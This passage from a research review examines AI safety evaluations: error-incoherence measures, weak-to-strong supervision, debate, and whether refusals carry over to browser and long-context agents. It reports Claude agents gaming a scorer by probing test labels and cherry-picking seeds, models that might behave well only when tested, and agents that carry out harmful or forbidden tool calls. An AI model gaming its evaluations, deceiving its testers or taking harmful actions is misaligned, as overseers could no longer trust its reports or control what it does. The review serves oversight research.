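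The pattern on GPQA was similar. Results were less uniform in other model families. Error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions tended to rise with model size in the Gemma 3 family but not in Llama 3. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

The result was clearer on the synthetic task, where bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. But these networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and they only imitated one simple search program. A smooth trend is even more likely in this setting than on the Hex boards described earlier, and the setting is less like an office agent's work.

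### Extrapolating to highly capable systems

Hägele and colleagues expect that when advanced AI systems fail on complex tasks, they will mostly fail in inconsistent ways, causing something like industrial accidents. They argue that people will give more capable models longer tasks, that errors become less consistent on longer tasks, and that greater capability does not reliably reverse this.

This forecast holds only if tasks remain hard for the models doing them. A question that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one, and larger models were more consistent on easy questions. If models improve faster than their tasks get harder, error-incoherence could fall.

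Reasoning length also tracks difficulty for models better than it tracks difficulty for people. Accuracy falls as length rises, and different models tend to reason longest about the same questions. But on GPQA, which has difficulty labels from people, models reasoned for about the same time in the three hardest categories. So one can't use the trend to predict how incoherent a model's errors would be on a job that would take a person a week.

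When scoring is pass or fail, a rising trend can't continue indefinitely either. It must turn down once the tasks become hard enough, because error-incoherence can't be higher than the success rate. An agent that passes 30% of its tests has an error-incoherence of at most 0.30, and one that fails every test has an error-incoherence of zero.

Conversely, deliberate failures can score as incoherent if they are rare. An agent that deliberately does something unsafe in 1% of runs on every task has an error-incoherence of 0.99. A very capable system that seldom fails could easily score close to 1, and the score would be almost no evidence of its motives.

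### Criticisms and replies

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that errors became less consistent on longer tasks but disputes much of what the researchers inferred. One objection is that a small bias can still be dangerous. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asks why anyone should feel reassured that it won't pursue goals against their interests.

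One of the researchers replied under the post that this would be a much better position to be in, because the bad behaviour would be less likely to be consistent across copies of the model or over time. That is a good answer for harms that need many runs to work towards the same end, but it is less reassuring if a single run can empty a bank account. The amount of use also matters. In the invented example, the older model would have a squared bias of 0.12 if it did the wrong thing every time on 12% of tasks, and the newer model would have 0.04 if it did so on 4%. If the company gave the newer model ten times as many tasks, it would consistently do the wrong thing on more than three times as many tasks as the older model did.

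Another dispute concerns the word "incoherence", which the researchers originally used for their measure. Suppose an agent picks a different wrong goal in each run and pursues it skilfully for a week. Most people would call each run coherent, but the differences between runs would count as variance under the measure. In the discussion of RobertM's post, a researcher conceded that the term had caused confusion and that the study had not examined whether errors *within* a run were related. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The team later changed the term to "error-incoherence" and revised its own blog post.

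Bias is also ambiguous. RobertM points out that the small networks in the synthetic task were biased because they couldn't do better, not because they were inclined towards a wrong goal. The same applies to a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question. The measured balance between bias and variance therefore mostly reflects two kinds of incompetence, and is only weak evidence about how often a capable system would pursue a goal of its own.

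RobertM also argues that the study assumes models don't deceive their testers. A researcher answered that a deceptive model would show up as biased, because it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. That would be true after release, but a model that behaved well whenever it was tested would have made no errors in these experiments, so the trend would not include its bias.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, argues that error-incoherence combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If this is right, they could grow at different rates as tasks get harder, and an overall trend would be a poor guide to any one of them.

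One of the researchers defended extrapolation in a later reply, saying that trends in the error of AI models have often held from toy systems up to intelligent ones, and that such measurements should predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments. This is a reasonable case for measuring, but the study didn't test the extrapolation. The researchers could have fitted the trend to the smaller Qwen3 models, predicted the largest one's result on the hardest questions, and reported how far off the prediction was. The trend is so noisy that the prediction might well have been no better than assuming no change.

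### The missing safety test

The questions about AI risk come closest to measuring safety, but they only collect a model's answers about what it would do, without giving it a chance to act, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubts about questionnaires apply. When Sonnet 4 was repeatedly asked a question about being disconnected, it switched between two answers almost every time. The researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

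The evidence from these questions is also less uniform than the main result suggests. When Hägele and colleagues plotted the detailed results for the multiple-choice versions, they left out question sets with no noticeable trend. For the open-ended versions, they measured only how much the answers varied, because there was no clear way to measure bias.

SWE-bench involves long agent tasks, but its errors are failed software tests rather than unsafe acts. None of the experiments measured whether unsafe acts become less consistent as an agent's task gets longer.

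The forecast also doesn't cover reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no important mismatch between what was rewarded and what was intended. They worry that consistent errors would dominate as models improve if there were such a mismatch, and they conclude that research on reward hacking becomes relatively more important.

### Consistency on GAIA

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency on agent tasks whose difficulty levels did not depend on the models' reasoning. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, the set of assistant tasks mentioned earlier. Where possible, they used the setting that minimises randomness in a model's output. GAIA's three levels range from simple lookups to tasks that require an agent to coordinate several tools.

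They measure *outcome consistency* by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. A task scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

All the models were less accurate on harder tasks, but outcome consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistency rose because some models failed the hard tasks every time.

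The two studies' measures are closely related, because outcome consistency equals one minus four times the variance. We can therefore work out what the GAIA results imply for error-incoherence. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model's accuracy falls from 80% on easy tasks to 50% on hard ones.

| | Outcome consistency | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
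| Hard tasks, if consistency rises | 0.70 | 0.075 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Hard tasks, if consistency falls | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Error-incoherence must have fallen for any model that became both less accurate and more consistent on harder tasks, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that it rose with longer reasoning. The last row shows that error-incoherence can fall even when a model becomes less consistent. The GAIA results therefore don't support a general rule that errors become less consistent as tasks get harder.

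Differences in method might explain the conflict. GAIA's levels are not based on how long a model reasons, and its scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) also lists only 26 tasks at GAIA's hardest level, compared with 53 and 86 at the other two. Two agents in that paper succeeded on 57.7% and 46.2% of the hardest tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

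The studies do agree that greater capability doesn't reliably make models more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. They also found that, for most models, cost and effort varied more from run to run on harder tasks. This fits the idea that an agent's behaviour becomes less predictable on hard tasks, even when its success or failure is no harder to predict.

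Researchers could compare the studies more directly by calculating error-incoherence from the GAIA runs twice, grouping the tasks first by official level and then by the number of actions the agents took. If error-incoherence fell with the official level but rose with the number of actions, the choice of difficulty measure would explain much of the disagreement. To learn about safety, they would need to repeat this with unsafe acts instead of failed tasks, and five runs per task would probably be too few if those acts were rare.

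## Supervision and training methods carried from small tests to large models

GAIA and SWE-bench are easy to score because every task has a known correct result. People who supervise very capable AI systems often won't have such a result to check against. They might have to judge a million lines of code they can't follow, and then train the system on judgments that are partly wrong. Researchers can't yet test that situation directly, so they study smaller versions and hope the methods that work there will carry over to larger models.

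### Weak-to-strong supervision

In *weak-to-strong supervision*, a weaker model stands in for the human supervisors and a stronger model stands in for the very capable system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment, and later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the same three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Its score on the task is the weak score.
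2. Train a large model on the small model's labels, including the wrong ones. Its score is the result.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

*Performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is then

PGR = (result − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

If the weak score is 60, the result is 75 and the ceiling is 80, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with all correct labels. The large model can do better than its teacher because it already learned much about the task in earlier training, so the labels mainly have to specify which task to do.

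PGR does not show how large the gap is. A one-point error in the result changes PGR by 0.05 when the weak score and the ceiling are 20 points apart, but by 0.5 when they are 2 points apart. Calculating the ceiling also requires correct labels, so nobody can measure PGR on tasks that people cannot check, which are the tasks the method is meant for.

Burns and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

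| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of text questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap is small | PGR falls |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low |

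Students beat their teachers in nearly every case, so the direction of the effect carried over between tasks, but the trend with student size did not. A researcher with only the text results would have predicted that PGR on chess would rise with student size, but it fell. In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) also found that PGR fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened.

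The best remedy differed between tasks too. On the text questions, Burns and colleagues rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, helped on chess but brought only small gains on text and none on predicting people's preferences.

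These experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be. The models were trained on much text written by people who could do the tasks, but such text may not exist for superhuman work. Future models may also be very good at imitating their human supervisors, including their mistakes, while the large models in these experiments were surprisingly bad at copying the small models' mistakes.

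### Methods found by Claude agents

In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that AI agents had found much better weak-to-strong methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from the Qwen family. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer, much like the one where Burns and colleagues got their worst results.

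Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method reached 0.97.

The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and so tune their methods to the test. Some agents trained models with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. Agents also worked out the correct labels for individual test items by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the company detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task.

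Tasks that the agents had not worked on while developing the methods provide better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to judging whether mathematical answers and computer programs were correct, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human-tuned baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

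One agent found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. Such shortcuts also scored well on the harder problems that the researchers had reserved for testing, so testing on harder problems of the same kind would not have been enough to expose them.

### The null result in production

Wen and colleagues next tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of preferences about how helpful chat replies were. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

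Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method was tried on a production model. The company's summary says it was the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reported that the winning method's effect had vanished. The research post says it was a method with a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment. The post is probably more reliable because it is more specific. If it is right, the researchers have not reported trying the method with a PGR of 0.97 on a production model.

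The method in the research post tries to correct the teacher's labels before training the student. It prompts the untrained student to pick the better of two replies, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on each type of example and uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's answers with the teacher's labels.

Suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time on such examples, but the student gives B a 90% chance of being better. The odds in favour of A are then (0.7/0.3) × (0.1/0.9), or about 0.26, a probability of 21%, so the method changes the label to B. If the student gives B only a 52% chance, the probability of A is 68%, so the label stays A. If the student is close to undecided on most examples, the method mostly trains it on the teacher's original labels.

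Wen and colleagues think this is roughly what happened. Sonnet 4's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B, and they suggest letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal. They didn't try this, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

Several other explanations remain open:

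- **The model changed.** A method that suits a 4-billion-parameter model may not suit Sonnet 4. The researchers did not report trying it on models of intermediate size.
- **The task changed.** The results on code show that a change of task can ruin a method even when the models stay the same. That makes this explanation credible, but the researchers didn't test it for the production data.
- **There was little room to improve.** The post doesn't give a weak score or a ceiling for Sonnet 4. A gain of 0.5 points would be a fortieth of a 20-point gap but half of a one-point gap.
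- **The test had too little statistical power.** If the models trained with and without the method differed in correctness on 10% of questions, researchers would need about 31,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.5 points.

Low statistical power alone probably did not hide a benefit as large as the one in the small experiment. On a 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.78 is a gain of more than 15 points, which even a rough test would detect. Low power could have hidden the benefit if the gap was also small.

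The model and the task changed at the same time, so the result can't show which mattered. To separate them, researchers could run the method on the small Qwen model with the production data and on Sonnet 4 with the original chat data, but they would need to measure the weak score and the ceiling in both cases. If the method worked on Sonnet 4 with the original data, the model's size would not be the main obstacle.

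### Ten alignment failures

Methods transferred to larger models more successfully in a second Anthropic study, from August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

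The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

headroom closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The score resembles PGR, but a 1 means perfect performance rather than the performance the model could achieve with correct labels. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve one of them got an overall score of zero.

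They then used the methods to train larger models, some of which came from a different model family.

| Failure | Headroom closed on the small model | Larger model's size, relative to the small one |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 1.8 times, different family |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times, different family |
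| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times, different family |
| Hallucination | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times, different family |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) | 26% | 2 times |

These percentages are the best of roughly 150 attempts in most cases, so some of the improvement is luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested each failure on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method beat the untrained small model on all ten benchmarks, and the gains held on the larger models.

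The researchers also tested the methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The conversations had one, three or five turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every combination of failure type and conversation length, and the improvement also held on the larger models.

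The size of a benchmark gain poorly predicted the improvement in these audits. The methods for deception and prompt injection closed similar shares of the benchmark headroom, 82% and 79%. In three-turn audits of the small models, the prompt injection rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the deception rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. These drops covered 86% and 28% of the distance to a perfect rating of 1.

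Benchmark rankings also stopped being useful near the top. Chen and colleagues audited four methods each for deception and sycophancy, ranging from the bottom of the benchmark ranking to the top. For deception, the method near the middle was rated 5.4 and the top method 5.7 (lower is better), a difference within the margin of error. The bottom method was rated 8.1, worse than no training. For sycophancy, agents that had to propose unusual ideas found a method that closed 34% of the headroom, compared with 23% for the ordinary search after a similar number of attempts, but the method that closed 34% did worse in the audits.

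Methods developed on a single benchmark often did not carry over even to other benchmarks for the same failure. One prompt-injection method closed 71% of the headroom on the benchmark the agents had used. On three others, it closed 69%, 2% and −12%. A developer who checked only the first of those three would have concluded that the method generalised well. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of agents each worked on a different benchmark. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks that a team had not seen was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

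All ten winning methods also made their models worse at following instructions, and five of them lowered instruction-following scores by 9.5 to 12 points. The study's check for lost ability could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. When agents worked on ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring attempt closed 48% of the headroom, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best attempt that passed their checks closed 22%.

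The agents also worked on a production model. Unlike in the Sonnet 4 test, the researchers carried over the search procedure and let it find a new solution, instead of reusing one from a small model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours searching for training data that would make an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 safer. The best set, about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was also trying to improve the Petri audit results, so those results are not an independent test.

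This makes the two studies less contradictory than they look. In the August study, methods found on small models worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but the researchers had deliberately chosen small models with substantial room to improve. Neither study has shown that a method found on a small model improves a production model. For developers who have the resources, repeating the search on the large model is currently better supported by evidence than copying the method from a small one.

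### Debate before a weaker judge

Another way to supervise a more capable system is *debate*, in which two copies of the system argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that the judge will see through a false argument more easily when an equally capable opponent points out its flaws.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) compared debate with consultancy and direct answering on nine tasks. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. In direct answering, the judge gets no help. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. All four models are now several generations old.

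| Kind of task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about an article that only the debaters can see | Better | Better, except with the weakest judge |
| Mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge | Better | Depends on the judge |
| Questions with images | Better | No significant difference |

Debate's advantage over direct answering was clearest when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, as in the tasks that earlier research had mostly used. When the judge could see everything, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better as a judge with debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse with debate than alone. The encouraging results from reading tests therefore carried over only weakly to tasks where the judge lacks skill instead of information, and supervising very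 capable AI will involve many such tasks.

Debate consistently beat consultancy, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. When the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, consultancy matched or beat debate for most judges and tasks. Debate still made judges much better at noticing when the more capable model was wrong.

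An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose a judge accepts a consultant's answer 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. In debate, the judge accepts the same model's answer 82% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong.

| How often the stronger model is right | Judge's accuracy with consultancy | Judge's accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% |
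| 84% | 77% | 75% |

The ranking of debate and consultancy changes when the stronger model is right about 79% of the time. Consultancy could therefore look better in a test on easy questions, which the model usually gets right, even though debate would do better on harder ones. This assumes that the judge behaves the same way as the questions get harder, which researchers would have to check.

### Later tests of debate

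*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer version of consultancy and more recent models. One model proposed its own solution to a programming or logic problem, and in debate a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The gains below are in points of macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

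| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

Debate worked well for code with the larger Qwen pair, although the gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Someone who had tested only the smaller pair would have concluded that debate was useless for code.

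According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairs that gained and failed for the two that did not. With only five pairs, this is still a hypothesis, but a developer can measure both conditions before relying on debate. The length of the argument mattered much less, as one critique without rebuttals provided nearly all of the benefit.

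A larger gap in ability between judge and debaters does not always help, however. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared several forms of supervision in four games. At a given difference in strength, debate succeeded most often, but every form succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

Most of these experiments use a weak model in place of a human judge, but people seem to benefit from debate too. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either a debate or one-sided advice. Among those who began with mainstream beliefs, 8.6% of judgments changed from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.9% after one-sided advice.

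It is less clear that weak models are good substitutes for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries to human and AI judges. The humans' judgments improved, but the weaker models' results ranged from significant improvement to a decline in accuracy. If this holds on other topics, tests with AI judges could underestimate how much debate would help human supervisors. In all of these studies, someone can still check the debaters' answers, so neither human nor AI judges have been tested on arguments that no human expert could assess.

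## Refusal of harmful requests, from chat to agents

Developers have for years trained language models to refuse clearly harmful requests, such as writing a scam email. They have mostly tested these refusals in conversation, where the harm consists of text that a grader can read. Many of the same models now also operate browsers, edit files and send messages. A developer with only chat results has to assume that a model that refuses to write a scam email will also refuse to send one.

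### From chatbot to browser agent

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, tested this assumption with 100 harmful requests, each in a chat version and a browser version. For example, a chatbot might be asked for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, and a browser agent might be asked to write that email to a particular address on a webmail page. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests as a chatbot but attempted 74% as a browser agent.

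The model and the harmful aim of each request stayed the same, and GPT-4o graded most of the results in both settings, but several other things changed at once. The browser requests added practical details such as an address, and often a final step such as sending or posting the text. The model also received the scaffold's instructions, a description of the web page and a record of its earlier actions, and it could click and type over several steps.

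Kumar and colleagues tested two of these changes separately. They put about 25,000 tokens of a Wikipedia page in front of each chat request, which raised the unsafe rate only for Gemini 1.5. They also gave the models dummy tools, such as one for sending email, and the models refused about as often as before. So neither long text nor tools alone seems to explain GPT-4o's result. The researchers suspect that developers had left agent tasks out of safety training, but they didn't test this.

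Repetition could also explain part of the increase. In some of the published logs, an agent refused several steps in a row and then clicked a button anyway, whereas a chatbot passes the test by refusing once. If a model had an independent 12% chance of complying at each of ten steps (the step limit in one of the study's experiments), it would comply at least once in 72% of runs. That is close to 74%, but the match may be a coincidence, because 12% is the share of requests that GPT-4o complied with, not its chance of complying with any given request. Sending the chatbot each request ten times would help show whether repetition contributes to the increase.

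GPT-4o was also an extreme case. The table shows the unsafe rates of all eight browser agents, first for plain requests and then after the researchers also tried four known attacks on each request an agent had refused.

| Model behind the agent | Plain request | Plain request or any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 10% | 75% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 41% |
| o1-preview | 13% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 75% |
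| o1-mini | 24% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 100% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.70, so results on plain requests predicted the agents' ranking under attack fairly well, but predicted their actual rates poorly. Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus had nearly the same rate on plain requests, but their rates under attack differed by 34 points.

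All of these models are several generations old. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six newer models in six regulated fields and found that they still attempted forbidden tool calls while refusing in text. This happened 219 times even under system prompts (standing instructions) that stressed safety. That figure can't be compared with GPT-4o's 12% and 74% because it is a count rather than a rate, but it shows that newer models still have the problem.

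The wording of the system prompt changed the results by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. The 57-point change is nearly as large as GPT-4o's 62-point rise from chat to browser. A developer who tests an agent with one system prompt and releases it with another may therefore learn little from the test.

*Mind the GAP* also tested controls that check tool calls while the agent runs. The controls reduced information leaks for all six models but had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls. How effective the controls appear therefore depends on whether an evaluation counts leaks or attempts.

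### Longer context

An agent's context, all the text the model receives at each step, grows as the agent works. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested the effect of context length by adding up to 200,000 tokens of filler to harmful agent tasks from AgentHarm. They used the easiest version of the tasks, with step-by-step instructions, so that the models could complete them when there was no filler. The results below are for random filler placed after the task.

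| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks as filler increased | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

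The range for Grok reflects a discrepancy in the paper. The final refusal rate is about 10% in the abstract but 40% (half of 80%) in the results section.

The direction differed partly because GPT-4.1-nano started with a refusal rate too low to fall much, and Grok started with one too high to rise much. If long filler made the models' responses depend less on the request, low refusal rates would tend to rise and high ones to fall.

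Some of the responses counted as refusals may also have come from inability. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. For example, a model that loses track of a request among 200,000 random tokens may reply that it can't help, and a grader could count that as a refusal. Another model that loses track of the request might not refuse, because it no longer recognizes that the request is harmful. If a model refuses harmless tasks as often as harmful ones at a given context length, its refusals at that length are not evidence of safety.

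Differences in safety training could also matter, as could any filters added by the companies through which the researchers accessed the models. The study can't separate these causes.

Grok's falling refusal rate is less alarming because at 200,000 tokens the model couldn't complete even harmless tasks. The invented numbers below show why a forecast needs both facts.

| Out of 100 harmful requests | Short context | Long context | Long context, more capable model |
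|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Tries and fails | 2 | 60 | 6 |
| Completes the harmful task | 18 | 0 | 54 |

The fall in completed harm from 18 to 0 is another floor effect, because a more capable model that refused just as often would complete 54. Refusal and ability therefore need to be forecast separately.

The type and position of the filler also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano did better with stories or encyclopedia articles than with random tokens, and did worst with descriptions of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok did better when the filler came before the task than after it. In a long office job, the instructions come first and the text from the work accumulates after them, which is the less favourable order. But that text is mostly coherent, so a trend measured with random tokens may exaggerate the decline.

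### More turns under pressure

Each added turn in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* let a simulated user press the agent again to cut corners, whereas filler only lengthens the context. Raising the limit from 4 turns to 10 increased the unsafe rate, most clearly for long-horizon instability, where small errors build up over many steps.

Each of the 180 scenarios ran once at each limit, so the results form pairs. The reported p-value of 0.035 comes from a test that compares how many pairs changed in each direction. To produce that value, 17 scenarios must have gone from safe to unsafe and 6 from unsafe to safe. Among the long-horizon instability scenarios, all 6 changes were from safe to unsafe. Among the other 145 scenarios, 11 became unsafe and 6 became safe, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.33).

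The researchers had included extra scenarios for long-horizon instability and objective drift, two risk types they expected to be sensitive to length. In objective drift, the agent gradually replaces its original goal, and the unsafe rate for this type was 22 out of 35 at both limits. Each of the two types made up about a fifth of the comparison but a sixteenth of the full benchmark. With all 16 types weighted equally, the overall unsafe rate would rise from about 35% to 40%, instead of from 43% to 49%. The increase is similar, but both rates are lower, so the overall unsafe rate depends on the mix of risks the testers choose.

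A four-turn test would still catch many failures. In a separate analysis of 170 unsafe episodes, 93 first became unsafe in the agent's first two turns. The comparison can't show whether the extra failures came from the longer history or from the extra pressure. To find out, testers could add six harmless turns to some episodes and six turns of pressure to others.

### Safety rules from earlier in a conversation

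An agent can also break a rule when nobody asks it to do anything harmful. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCARBench, a test in which a user states a safety rule and later resumes the task without repeating it. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. After 84 messages of unrelated conversation, the user asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file. The agent should make the backup first and then delete the file. Refusing would be wrong, since the user is honest and the task is legitimate.

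SCARBench has 103 such scenarios in four matched versions. The history is either short or long, and the final request either restates the rule or leaves it out. The task, the tools and the rule itself stay the same. The table shows how often each model completed the task but broke the rule, averaged over five runs of every scenario.

| Model | Short history, rule restated | Short history, not restated | Long history, rule restated | Long history, not restated |
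|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

For GPT-5.5, the rate rose when the history was long and the user did not restate the rule, but neither condition alone made a difference. The model was probably capable of doing the tasks safely, because it safely completed 88.7% of them after a long history when the user restated the rule.

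Shen and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't identify a forgetting mechanism. The rule was still in the context. The model might also have taken the new request as dropping the old condition, although one would then expect more violations after a short history as well.

Llama-3.1-8B's result is harder to interpret because the model seldom completed a task safely, even with the rule restated. The study's main measure counts a pair of runs, both after a long history, only if the model completes the task safely with the rule restated and unsafely without it. Few of Llama's pairs could therefore count, which largely explains its low score of 8.5%, compared with 11.5% for GPT-5.5 (lower is better). With the rule left out, Llama safely completed only 3.5% of the tasks and made no meaningful progress on half of them.

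Repeating an old rule should help if the problem is that models don't apply it, and it did. Shen and colleagues built a defence that stores each rule when the user states it, restates it when a related task comes up, and checks the agent's actions against it. With this defence, GPT-5.5 broke no rules in 515 runs after a long history, and it safely completed 94.0% of the tasks, up from 76.3% without it. If repeated runs of a scenario tend to turn out alike, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%.

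On Qwen3.5-4B, restating the relevant rule, without checking the model's actions, cut the unsafe rate from 31.1% to 4.3%. A reminder that left the model to find the rule itself cut it only to 28.0%.

These results probably understate the problem for a week-long job. SCARBench's "long" histories contain only about 6,000 tokens, while Hadeliya and colleagues tested up to 200,000. The combination of a long history and an unstated rule reduced safe completion in all seven models, so the direction of the effect seems fairly reliable for rules of this kind, which all require one action before another. But two history lengths are too few to tell whether the unsafe rate levels off or keeps rising as histories grow. Versions with 12,000 and 24,000 tokens would be easy to add because the tasks could stay the same.

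The rules in SCARBench also came from a user's message. The company in the earlier example put its rules in the standing instructions, and a model might give those more weight.

### Reporting task success beside safety

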